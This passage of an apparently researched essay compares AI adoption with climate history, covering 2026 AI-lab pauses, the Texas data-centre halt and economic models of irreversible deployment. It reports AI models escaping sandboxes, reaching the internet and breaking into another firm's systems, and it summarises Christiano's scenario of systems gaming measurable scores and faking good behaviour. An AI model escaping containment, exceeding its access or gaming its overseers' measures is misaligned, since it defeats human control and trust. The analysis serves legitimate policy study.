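In the Chinese case, partial investment in clean power surprisingly increases emissions. Running the most capable system entirely on fossil power would cost $42 billion, more than the $34 billion it is worth, so the company grows only as fast as its renewable supply and emits nothing. Once renewables can cover 72% of that system's power, the savings make it profitable. The company then moves straight to it and buys the other 28% from fossil plants, which emit about 48 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

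The government in the model tolerates this because the last renewable plants are expensive and AI helps people cope with climate damage. As the climate worsens, the fossil-powered AI that provides this help becomes more valuable. Gui and Dai call this the "adaptation trap". In the European case a worsening climate also makes AI more valuable, but the company won't expand without cheap electricity, so the government has to build more renewables to get the benefit. They call this the "adaptation pathway".

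To avoid the trap, a government can make the last part of the renewable supply cheaper, for instance by speeding up permits and grid connections. It can also make fossil-powered computing more expensive with a carbon price or a rule that companies match their electricity use with clean power.

The estimates are sensitive to assumptions and method. Raising *θ* by 5% in the Chinese case cuts the clean share from 72% to 45%. Each estimate of *λ* rests on three yearly observations, and Gui and Dai say that other methods can reverse the Chinese and European classifications but not the American one. The 0.6% figure also understates how clean American AI is, because it counts only dedicated contracts and treats all grid power as fossil, while about two-fifths of American electricity comes from non-fossil sources.

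The model also covers only a single period and leaves out how long power plants last. It explains why a company would choose fossil power, but the difficulty of giving it up later comes from the plants' 40-year lifetimes. The rush to build gas plants in the United States is at least consistent with the American case.

### Rivalry with China

President Trump has rejected calls to slow AI down, and American opponents of restraint regularly point to China. In *China, America's Chief Competitor in AI, Is Using Data Centers*, for example, the Institute for Energy Research, a free-market think tank, argues that China is stirring up American opposition to data centres. It cites a report that Chinese operators used ChatGPT to draw comic strips about rising electricity bills, and the social network X's announcement that it had found 200 China-linked accounts.

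Two hundred accounts are unlikely to explain the result of a statewide election. Musk owns X, and his AI company is planning data centres in Texas. The argument can still be politically effective, because it makes complaints about water or noise look like help for a foreign rival.

Rivalry between states also slows cuts in carbon emissions, but with AI a government may fear for its security as well as its income. Anthropic faced a similar problem with rival companies in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

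Barnett expected voters who rely on AI to resist restraining it. So far, many voters have opposed data centres. Candidates who called for a pause on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia in November, and dozens of local measures against data centres passed. But people who object to a data centre may still use a chatbot every day, so these votes are weak evidence of whether they would give up AI.

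### Pauses at the AI companies

Some companies did slow down in 2026. OpenAI paused part of its training in August after an unreleased model escaped the closed environment it was running in (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer. OpenAI paused again in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

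OpenAI's September pause in frontier model training ended on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its systems. They found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it has fixed. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had separately found several weaknesses earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told them it had repaired those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

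These pauses show that a leading company can stop training, fix something and start again. They were also cheap. The September pause covered training and OpenAI's internal use of its most advanced models, so customers could keep paying for existing products. If a company has $60 billion of servers that last six years, the servers lose about $27 million of value a day. Leaving them all idle would cost about $300 million for 11 days and $10 billion for a year. In a long pause, the company could avoid much of that loss by using the servers to run its existing models.

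A long pause would hurt a company mainly by letting competitors catch up. Open-weight models trail the leading ones by about four months on Epoch AI's measure. An 11-day pause uses up less than a tenth of that lead, but a company that paused alone for a year would probably fall behind models that anyone can download. A compulsory pause for every company would prevent this, and in that respect it could be easier to bear than a voluntary one. But a company that pauses voluntarily also decides when to resume, and none of the 2026 pauses tested how companies, lenders and governments would act if somebody else made that decision.

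### The halt in Texas

Texas came closer to testing a compulsory pause, though on construction rather than on training. The state has a quarter of America's planned AI construction, according to *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026). On 3 August 2026 its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a grid connection and halted approvals until it was complete (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). The grid operator, ERCOT, had connection requests for an estimated 474 GW (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*), about nine-tenths of it for data centres. The total was more than five times the state's record demand. In September Abbott extended the halt to environmental permits.

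In October campaigners noticed that the state's environmental agency was still approving some construction permits despite the halt, and the agency responded by shutting down its automated filing system (Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*). On 3 November Abbott lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised to keep approvals frozen until the legislature passed new rules. Ten days later Abbott's office told the agency that ERCOT had finished gathering information, and the agency resumed permitting on 16 November, 15 weeks after the first order. ERCOT had not yet published its findings, which it planned to present to regulators on 10 December.

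One of the first permits went to a $24 billion SpaceX data centre (FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*). Other builders are hurrying to get approval before Hinojosa takes office on 19 January 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn*. The timing suggests possible industry pressure, but the public record doesn't establish it, and the completed survey could also explain the timing.

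The rush shows how the threat of a pause can speed up the construction it is meant to prevent. A political scientist quoted in La Nación's *Antes de que asuma Hinojosa* says that a moratorium could cover new data centres but not freeze those already under construction. Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits* reports that Hinojosa has said she does not think she can stop approved projects either. Each permit issued before January therefore reduces the number of projects her moratorium can cover.

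Lasting rules may still come from the legislature. A majority of the Texas Senate has sponsored a bill on data centres' cooling, water reporting, grid connections and tax breaks, which would take effect in September 2027. New York has imposed a one-year ban on new data centres above 50 megawatts. Both measures would restrain construction, but neither would require operating data centres to shut down.

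## Harms that become visible late

Texans who wanted fewer data centres could point to noise, water use and rising electricity bills. Carbon dioxide, by contrast, has no colour or smell, and for more than a century after the first steam engines hardly anyone could point to damage from it. By the time the damage was noticeable, people depended on the machines that emit it. If an AI system did harm that took years to appear, its users might likewise have no reason to object until giving it up had become difficult.

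### Why people noticed the warming late

The slow warming of the ocean explains only part of the delay before harms become visible, since a tonne of carbon dioxide has most of its effect on air temperature within about a decade. Natural variability and air pollution also hid the warming trend.

Global temperature rises and falls naturally. During an El Niño, warm water spreads across the tropical Pacific, and the planet can be 0.1 or 0.2 °C warmer than it was the year before. Today's emissions add about 0.02 °C a year, so human-caused warming takes five to ten years to match one of these swings. In the 1950s, when people emitted about a fifth as much carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, matching one took decades.

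Burning coal and oil also releases sulphur, which forms sulphate particles that cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. From the 1940s to the 1970s global temperature hardly rose, although carbon dioxide levels did, and climate scientists attribute much of that pause to sulphate. The IPCC estimated in 2021 that greenhouse gases had warmed the planet by 1.0 to 2.0 °C by the 2010s, while other human influences, mainly aerosols (fine particles such as sulphate), had cooled it by up to 0.8 °C. At the midpoints of these ranges, this cooling was hiding about a quarter of the greenhouse warming. Sulphate washes out of the air within weeks, so the hidden warming appears soon after sulphur emissions stop.

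AI assistance could hide a loss of skill in much the same way. A claims handler who is getting worse at the job will still submit good assessments as long as the AI produces them, so the loss becomes visible only when the system goes down. The experiment with logic puzzles found this kind of masking, but most trials so far have found little or no loss of skill.

### What scientists could work out in 1979

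Scientists could study the warming from carbon dioxide before thermometers clearly showed it. In July 1979 nine of them, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, spent five days at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, working out how more carbon dioxide would affect the climate. The White House science office had asked the National Academy of Sciences to check the existing studies. *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (Charney, Arakawa et al., 1979) estimates how the climate would respond if carbon dioxide rose on a known schedule, leaving aside how much fuel people would burn.

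Jule Charney's study group knew from direct measurements that the concentration of carbon dioxide had risen from 314 parts per million in 1958 to 334 in 1979. Calculations tested against laboratory measurements put the extra heating from a doubling of carbon dioxide at about 4 watts per square metre, give or take 25%. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps still more heat, so the eventual warming would be larger than carbon dioxide alone would cause. The group looked for anything that might cancel the warming, such as an increase in low cloud, and found nothing strong enough. They estimated that a doubling would cause about 3 °C of warming, plus or minus 1.5 °C. The IPCC's best estimate is still 3 °C. On the fortieth anniversary of the group's meeting, Nicholls (2019) called its report an exemplar of good science and praised the success of its predictions.

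Most modellers had assumed that only the top 70 metres or so of the ocean warmed quickly, which would let the air catch up within about a decade. Charney and his colleagues thought that deeper water might also absorb heat and delay the warming by several decades, in which case people might get no warning until a large change was inevitable. Verner Suomi, who chaired the academy's Climate Research Board, wrote in the foreword, "A wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late."

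The Charney report's figures allow a rough estimate of committed warming in 1979. Carbon dioxide had risen from about 290 parts per million before industrialisation to 334, which is a fifth of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (each doubling has about the same effect). At the report's estimate of 3 °C per doubling, that gives 0.6 °C of warming, with a range of 0.3 to 0.9 °C. Thermometers had recorded about 0.3 °C since the late nineteenth century, and nobody could yet prove that people had caused it. Anyone with the report's figures could therefore work out that about another 0.3 °C was on its way if concentrations stayed where they were.

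If people had stopped emitting in 1979, most of the warming since then would not have happened, because the zero emissions commitment (ZEC), the further warming expected after emissions stop, is close to zero. The delay did harm mainly through what people burned and built while they waited. In 1995 the IPCC concluded that the balance of evidence suggested a discernible human influence on the climate. Between 1979 and 1995 people emitted about 90 billion tonnes of carbon from fossil fuels, compared with a little over 150 billion in all the years before.

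Charney's group could not foresee how much fuel people would burn. They calculated that carbon dioxide would double by about 2030 if fossil fuel use kept growing by 4% a year. Use grew more slowly, and the concentration is only a little over halfway to a doubling. A forecast for AI would rest almost entirely on guesses like the 4% growth rate.

### How much harm a growing technology can hide

A simple illustration shows how much a delay can conceal when a technology is spreading. Suppose people's use of it grows at a steady rate *g*, every hour of use does the same small amount of harm, and the harm appears *L* years later. At any moment people can see only the harm from use that is at least *L* years old. Total use up to that date is smaller than total use up to now by a factor of e^(−*gL*), so

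Visible share of the harm already caused = e^(−*gL*)

If use grows 2% a year and the lag is ten years, people can see 82% of the harm. If use doubles every year (*g* = 0.69) and the lag is five years, they can see only 3%, because five doublings multiply the total by 32. These lags are invented, since nobody has measured one for any slow AI harm.

| Lag | Use grows 2% a year | Use doubles every five years | Use doubles every year |
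| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 98% | 87% | 50% |
| 5 years | 90% | 50% | 3% |
| 10 years | 82% | 25% | 0.1% |

Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels grew by 2 to 3% a year over the twentieth century, so a ten-year lag hid only about a fifth of the warming. With a hundred-year lag, which is closer to how the sea behaves, only 14% of the harm would be visible at 2% growth. AI use has grown much faster than emissions did. ChatGPT reached more than 900 million weekly users, by OpenAI's count, in under four years. With growth that fast, a lag of a few years could hide most of an AI harm, though it would hide little of the harm from coal.

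Delayed harms weaken the argument that AI must be fairly safe because it has done little damage so far. Statisticians use a rule of thumb that if a harm has not occurred in *n* trials, its true rate is probably below 3 in *n*. Suppose people have used a system for 32 million person-years without a case of some injury. The rate would seem to be below about one case per 10 million person-years. But if the injury takes five years to appear and use has doubled every year, only a million of those person-years were long enough ago for the injury to have appeared, and the rate could be as high as one case per 330,000 person-years.

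A clean record over the whole period of use is good evidence against harms that appear at once, such as a chatbot giving dangerous instructions, but there may be no record for slower harms. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so nobody can yet know what ten years of daily use does to a person or an office.

None of this is evidence that a hidden harm exists, because today's record would look the same if AI did no slow harm. Someone who cites the 3% as a reason to think AI is dangerous has assumed the harm they set out to prove. The same arithmetic applied to mobile phones when they were spreading. Many people feared that phones would cause brain tumours years later, but tumour rates have not noticeably risen.

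If the harm were real, though, it would keep appearing for some time after people stopped using the system. In the example with yearly doubling, the visible harm would grow 32-fold in the five years after the last use. A delayed harm this large requires fast growth as well as a lag.

Real harms don't all appear after the same delay, so early cases can serve as a warning if somebody connects them with the cause. If half the cases appear after one year and half after nine, the average lag is five years, but people can see 25% of the harm, compared with 3% if every case took five years.

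### How AI could do harm gradually

The best-known accounts of gradual AI harm depend less on a fixed delay than on reasons people would fail to notice that something was going wrong.

In *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. It is easier to count reported crimes than to know how many crimes the police prevented, and easier to ask people whether they are satisfied than to help them live well. Machine learning works by trial and error, so it is best at goals that produce a quick score. As AI gets better at raising scores, the scores track what people wanted less closely. For an automated police force, the easiest way to reduce complaints might be to discourage people from complaining.

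For a while, people notice when AI systems raise their scores by tricks, and they choose better measures and ban the worst abuses. Then the systems become too complicated for people to correct unaided, so people hand the correcting to AI as well, and that AI works towards another measurable score.

The gap between the systems' scores and the goals those scores stand for stays hidden because the figures people would check, such as complaints, profits and satisfaction, are the ones the systems are working to improve. Christiano expects that people would get richer for a time and that thoughtful observers would disagree about whether things were going badly. He doubts that everyone would ever agree that they had gone badly. Correction fails because by then millions of systems are pursuing scores that a reform would lower, and a country that slowed down alone would fall behind economically and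 militarily. This would be harder to detect than warming because the systems could distort the measurements used to detect the harm, while carbon dioxide doesn't interfere with temperature measurements.

In the second, more dramatic part of his account, Christiano argues that training keeps whatever scores well, and that a system pursuing influence for its own sake would score well because pleasing its trainers is a good way to gain influence. Testing for good behaviour could then select for systems that merely look well behaved. A medium-sized failure might be a clear enough warning to make people act, but it may never happen if engineers promptly fix every small one. Eventually society relies on so many automated systems that it could not recover if they all failed together. From then on, an influence-seeking system has nothing to gain from cooperating, and a war or a cyberattack could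 set off a cascade of failures.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training that summer. So medium-sized warnings do happen, and companies do respond to them. That is mildly reassuring about sudden failures, but it is little evidence about harms that develop slowly without any such incident.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control without any AI seeking power. Governments, companies and cultures have served people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers, customers and audiences. As AI does more of these jobs better or more cheaply, that need weakens. In the economy, people lose first their jobs and then their part in decisions. In culture, AI produces much of what people read and watch. In politics, the state becomes efficient but stops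 depending on its citizens' participation. Each change makes the others easier. For example, a government that needs workers less has less reason to protect their wages.

Competition keeps the process going. Kulveit and colleagues quote an earlier paper by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, in which companies automate to work faster and then prefer to deal with other automated companies because they can keep up. Eventually the automated industries can sustain one another without people.

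In this account, people would not notice how much bargaining power they had lost. Suppose a port needs 500 dockers and then automates until it needs 20. Trade continues and prices may even fall, so the other 480 find out how much power they have lost only if they try to strike. Correction fails because striking and refusing to buy or pay work only against someone who needs the people's labour or money. Voting is the weak point in the argument, since a ballot counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. The argument therefore holds only if rulers respect elections partly because they need the public's cooperation. Some political scientists argue that governments funded by oil revenue are less accountable to their citizens, which would support this assumption, though Norway is a familiar exception.

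In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that harms people usually file under ethics or social policy can accumulate past a critical threshold and cause an existential catastrophe. She lists manipulation, threats to security, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. Each harm weakens society's ability to absorb shocks, until a shock it would once have survived leads to an irreversible collapse. She rejects the view, which she finds in Toby Ord's work, that an existential catastrophe has to be a single decisive event.

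Newspapers would report most of these harms as they happened, but society's remaining capacity to absorb more would stay hidden. An electricity grid that can survive the loss of any three lines supplies power just as well after it has lost two. A privacy regulator, a bank supervisor and an election commission might each deal competently with one problem while nobody was responsible for the total. Past the threshold, correction fails because new failures arrive faster than people can repair the old ones. As with Barnett's closing windows, nobody knows where the threshold lies.

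### Resistance and slow adoption

The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, thinks scenarios like these are implausible because the people in them hardly react. In the accounts of Kasirzadeh and Kulveit, he argues, every feedback makes matters worse. Real societies push back, as when English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812 and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters have demanded protective rules on the use of AI. Jedlička points out that the workers at risk now include many skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise.

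He adds that people act on what they believe about a technology, even if they are wrong, just as depositors who wrongly think a bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money. The expectation of superhuman AI could therefore cause an upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before anyone has built such a system. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to go separate ways, whereas Kulveit and colleagues foresee a global and permanent loss of influence.

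Jedlička notes that Kulveit and colleagues discuss revolt only briefly and assume that AI-equipped security forces would contain it. That assumption is the closest thing in their paper to a reply to him, but it depends on the state no longer needing people, so it can't explain why nobody would resist earlier.

Jedlička has a good case about resistance in general. Voters in three American states have just elected governors who promised to pause data centres. But people mostly fight harms they can see. The loom breakers knew which machine threatened their wages. Jedlička cites fossil fuels as a technology whose risk became clear only after it was deeply entrenched. Even large opposition can fall short, since environmental movements have had mass support for half a century while emissions kept rising. Two of the mechanisms he says the gradual scenarios neglect, lock-in and people's attachment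 to AI companions, would also make those scenarios more likely. He accepts that events could follow a gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted it.

In "AI as Normal Technology", an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to have time to adapt. They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing products and from adopting them, and argue that adoption takes decades because organisations have to change how they work. Factories had electric power for nearly 40 years before it did much for productivity, because owners first had to redesign the buildings around production lines.

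Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. One company's tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which would not help detect the illness early. Even in ordinary work, use was limited. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of all working hours. The share is probably higher now, more than two years later.

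Slow adoption would leave much less harm hidden. If hours of use doubled every five years instead of every year, people could see half of a harm with a five-year lag instead of 3%. Regulators would also have time to respond, as they did after the Flash Crash of 2010, when share prices suddenly plunged and automated trading probably played a part. They introduced new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading.

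Slow adoption does not guarantee that anyone will notice the harm, however. Fossil fuels took well over a century to spread. People also have to be able to trace the harm to its cause, and Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish cases where this is easy from cases where it is hard. When a self-driving car hits someone, it is fairly clear which product failed, and the self-driving company Cruise fell behind after it lost its licence. Critics blame social media for many social problems, but the research is still inconclusive and regulators have been slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Petrol cars did both kinds of harm, since people could count the crashes from the start but took generations to connect the exhaust with the climate.

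Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Kasirzadeh that gradual harms deserve more attention. They write that if AI is a normal technology, then inequality, the loss of social trust and the decline of the free press matter far more than a machine takeover. But they think these harms are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. They also attribute the harms to ordinary commercial behaviour, whereas Kasirzadeh's scenario relies heavily on cyberattackers and other hostile groups.

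Some people doubt there will be time to adapt. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI could soon do a century's worth of research in less than ten years, while people still think, meet and pass laws at the old speed. They compare this to a world in which technology advances normally but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If use of a technology also grew ten times as fast, at 20% a year instead of 2%, the visible share of a harm with a ten-year lag would fall from 82% to 14%.

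Narayanan and Kapoor anticipate this objection, arguing that the pace of adoption would hold back AI's effects however fast research went. Whether they are right depends on how much of the work of adoption AI can do itself. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an online response from 2026, attributes their essay's popularity mainly to wishful thinking. That may be fair, but it has no bearing on how fast hospitals and law firms change. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that many readers find their framework useful for thinking about the economy but remain unconvinced about safety.

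### Looking for a counterpart to the carbon dioxide record

Charney's group did not need evidence of damage because they had the carbon dioxide record. Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so one station on a mountain in Hawaii can track the world's total. The concentration reflects past emissions as well as current ones, and it rises before the damage does. Physicists also know roughly how much warming a given increase will bring. A measure for AI would need most of these properties to be as useful.

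Benchmark scores are easy to collect, but they measure what a model can do in a test. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that GPT-4's reported top 10% score on the American bar exam is very weak evidence that it can practise law. Such scores are a poor basis for estimating harm, just as the horsepower of the cars in a country's showrooms is a poor basis for estimating its emissions.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather track adoption. They want researchers to measure how many people use AI and how intensively, and to separate uses that help workers from uses that replace them. These data would be well worth having, but like yearly emissions they measure a flow, and nobody knows how much lasting harm, if any, an hour of use does. Reports of accidents and misuse are more like the temperature record, because they show harm that has already appeared.

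Withdrawal tests are the closest equivalent to the carbon dioxide record, at least for dependence. An employer could take AI away from a random sample of staff for one day a month and compare their work with what they did before the system arrived. The difference would be a stock, because it would reflect all the practice they had missed, and it would change before anyone lost the system for real. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial did something similar with 13 doctors. Running such tests across many professions for many years would be fairly cheap, but they need a baseline from before adoption, and many offices can no longer record one.

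Even with a good index of dependence on AI, we could not predict the effects on society. Charney's group could convert a carbon dioxide concentration into degrees of warming, with an error of 50% either way, but nobody can say what a 10% fall in people's unaided performance would do to a society.

The other accounts require different measures. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, statisticians should track how much institutions still need people, for instance through the share of tax revenue that comes from wages. Many governments already publish that figure, but it also changes with tax rates, trade and union strength, so a slow effect of AI would be as hard to detect as early warming was amid the temperature swings caused by El Niño. Kasirzadeh's threshold requires something like bank stress tests, in which regulators simulate a crash and calculate which banks would survive.

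Christiano's argument applies to all of these measures. If an employer gained from a good result on withdrawal tests, managers would coach their staff for test day. Climate scientists have some protection against this, because a country that misreports its emissions can't change what is in the air. In 1979 Charney's group could compare the 78 billion tonnes of carbon emitted from fossil fuels since 1958 with the 42 billion that had accumulated in the atmosphere. For AI, independent inspectors who chose the offices and days at random would provide a weaker version of the same check.

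Researchers who study AI have an advantage over climate scientists, who have no unwarmed planet to compare with ours. Countries and firms adopt AI at different speeds, so economists can compare them, as they did when Italy blocked ChatGPT. Because these comparisons need places that still use little AI, researchers have to collect the data before the late adopters catch up.

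## When to act if deployment cannot be undone

Governments, schools and companies have to decide how widely to use AI before researchers finish such comparisons. A wrong decision does limited damage if they can withdraw a system once they learn it is harmful. If they can't, they must consider waiting until they know more.

### What waiting is worth

Economists first studied this question in decisions about land and roads. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that people could develop now or later but never restore. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Both concluded that even risk-neutral analysts approve too many irreversible projects if they replace uncertain outcomes with averages. Averages leave out the option value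 of a project, which is the value of being able to choose differently later, when people know more.

Suppose a technology yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods (the units could be billions of dollars). There is a 25% chance that it also does harm of 30 in every period of use, and people find out whether it does after the first period. For simplicity, the second period counts as much as the first.

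If people deploy it at once, they can expect 10 − 0.25 × 30 = 2.5 in the first period. If they can withdraw it, they keep it in the second period only if it is harmless, which adds an expected 0.75 × 10 = 7.5, for a total of 10. If they can't withdraw it, the second period adds an expected 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 20 = 2.5, for a total of 5.

If they wait, they get nothing in the first period. If they can learn without deploying the technology whether it is harmless, for instance from laboratory tests, they deploy it in the second period only if it is, so waiting is worth 7.5. If they can learn this only through use, they deploy it in the second period without knowing, so waiting is worth 2.5.

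| Choice | Truth emerges anyway | Truth emerges only through use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deploy now, withdrawal possible | 10 | 10 |
| Deploy now, withdrawal impossible | 5 | 5 |
| Wait one period | 7.5 | 2.5 |

Waiting is the best choice only if withdrawal is impossible and the truth emerges anyway. Waiting is then worth 7.5, but an analyst who forgot that the truth would emerge would value it at 2.5 and deploy for 5. Arrow and Fisher called the difference, 7.5 − 2.5 = 5, quasi-option value. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) describes it as a tax that corrects this mistake. Subtracting 5 from the value of deploying leaves 0, less than the 2.5 for waiting, so the analyst waits.

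Deploying can be the right choice even when it cannot be undone. Fisher and Hanemann quote Arrow and Fisher's statement that irreversibility only reduces the benefits of a project, which people then weigh against the costs as usual. If the chance of harm in the example were 10% instead of 25%, irreversible deployment would be worth 14 and waiting 9. The two options would be worth the same at 20%.

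### Restraint has sunk costs too

The same reasoning can also justify less restraint, because some of the costs of restraint are irreversible too. A power company that installs equipment to clean its exhaust can't get the money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless, which economists call a sunk cost. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) describes this conflict in climate policy. People may want to emit less now in case the damage is permanent, or to invest less in pollution control now in case the investment is wasted.

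In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (1998; journal version 2000), Pindyck calls the damage that early action prevents a "sunk benefit". An ordinary comparison of costs and benefits ignores the fact that this benefit and the cost of acting are both sunk. The first omission makes acting now look worse than it is, and the second makes it look better. Pindyck summarises an earlier model of Kolstad's in which pollution never decays. If cutting emissions involves no sunk cost, the faster people expect to learn, the less they should emit at the start. If some of the cost is sunk, faster learning can mean they should emit either more or less at the start.

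Pindyck's own model shows how strong the case for waiting can be. A government can end emissions of a pollutant at any time, but must then commit to the whole cost for ever. The harm done by each unit of the pollutant changes unpredictably from year to year. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends acting as soon as the expected harm prevented equals the cost. Pindyck's government should instead wait until the harm is larger by the factor

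*γ* / (*γ* − 1), where, if the harm has no trend, *γ*(*γ* − 1) = 2*r* / *σ*²

Here *r* is the discount rate, or how much less a gain counts for each year it is delayed, and *σ* is the typical yearly change in the harm. If *r* is 4% and *σ* is 20%, *γ* is 2, so the government should act only once the harm reaches twice the break-even level. With the same *r*, *γ* is 1.4 if *σ* is 10% and 3.7 if *σ* is 40%.

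These factors are large partly because Pindyck assumes that the government can never reverse its decision. In practice, a carbon tax can be repealed, and Texas lifted its halt on data centre permits after 15 weeks. In this version of the model, Pindyck also assumes that each extra tonne does the same harm however much is already in the air, which leaves out the possibility that delay makes later emissions more damaging.

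Economists who have estimated the two effects disagree about which is larger for the climate. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for keeping options open holds more widely than economists had thought, but not if people strongly dislike uneven consumption over time.

A pause on AI would also cause losses that cannot be recovered. Chips lose value while they sit idle, and a patient who needed a medicine during the pause gains nothing from its discovery afterwards. But most of these losses stop growing when the pause ends, whereas a company that has published a model's weights can never take them back. This difference is a reason to wait before making some decisions about AI. It is a weaker reason for a long pause, during which research teams would break up and rival countries might pull ahead.

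### Two models of AI adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply the argument for waiting to a whole economy. Each sector can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. If so, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to the technology's power, and some of those sectors can't switch back to the old one. For example, they suggest that schools might be unable to give up chatbots even after finding that students learn less with them.

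A sector should adopt the new technology when

extra output this year > chance of a disaster this year × chance of being stuck × value lost if stuck

Their numerical example starts with a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous. If it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, which means a 5% chance in any year. Half of the sectors using it would be stuck. Multiplying the three gives a 0.5% chance a year that a given sector is stuck with the harm. A stuck sector loses its output for good and may suffer further damage. Even in the safest sectors, where the damage only cancels the output, the loss is worth 50 years of current output. The expected loss in those sectors is therefore a quarter of a year's output for each year of use. At the start, the new technology produces no more than the old one.

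The case for adopting gets stronger with time. The new technology's advantage over the old one grows, and each year without a disaster lowers the chance that the new technology is dangerous, from 20% at the start to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40.

| Growth rate of the new technology (old technology: 2%) | First sectors adopt | All sectors have adopted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.6% a year | after about 18 years | after about 40 years |
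| 3.8% a year | after about 9 years | after almost 60 years |

The faster technology starts earlier but takes longer to reach every sector. Its damage would grow faster along with its power, and a few years' delay gives up relatively little of its long-run benefit. This result depends on the damage being large. If the damage in each sector is smaller than that sector's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

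Firms in the model adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax can correct this. If a firm ignores damage equal to its whole output, the tax should start at 36% of its output for the slower technology and 250% for the faster one. The difference comes almost entirely from the 4% discount rate, which is 1.4 percentage points above the slower technology's growth rate but only 0.2 above the faster one's. The results are therefore a poor guide to the right number of years or the right tax, and Acemoglu and Lensman ask readers to interpret them with caution. They also show that a simpler rule, which bars the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date and lets the others choose, can do better than leaving firms alone.

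In the model, people learn about the danger at the same speed whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Acemoglu and Lensman say they assume this for simplicity, and argue that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead uses a two-period model in which the chance of discovering a harm, if one exists, equals the share of people who use the technology. If half of them use it in the first period, there is a 50% chance of discovering the harm before the second.

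The result is close to the right-hand column of the first table, but people can now also deploy at partial scale. With the example's numbers, the best choice depends on the chance of harm.

| Chance of harm | Best first-period use if withdrawal is possible | Best first-period use if it is not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | everyone | everyone |
| 25% | everyone | 75% |
| 35% | everyone | 46% |
| 45% | everyone | nobody |

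At a 35% chance of harm, the technology loses 0.5 on average in each period of full use, so someone who could never learn whether it is harmful would reject it. Limited use is still worth about 1.0 in total, because it may reveal harm before everyone adopts the technology, and finding no harm makes the technology look safer. If the technology can be withdrawn, full deployment is worth trying up to a 50% chance of harm. These figures follow from the payoffs in Gans's January 2024 manuscript, but some general formulas in the manuscript don't match those payoffs and would give different results. The published version, Gans (2025), still concludes that learning through use generally favours faster adoption, especially of technologies that people can give up.

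Fisher and Hanemann drew the same distinction in 1985. An oil company has to do some development, by drilling, to learn whether there is oil under the sea. But biologists can study the medicinal value of wild plants without clearing the forest. Fisher and Hanemann thought people usually learn about environmental costs in the second way, through research that requires no development.

Testers can assess some AI harms before release, for example by measuring a model's hacking ability on a simulated network. But *Economic Policy*'s summary, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real deployment. Gans adds that a social media algorithm can look harmless at first and still change how people behave once everyone uses it. The Acemoglu and Lensman model therefore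 fits hacking better, while Gans's model fits education and jobs better.

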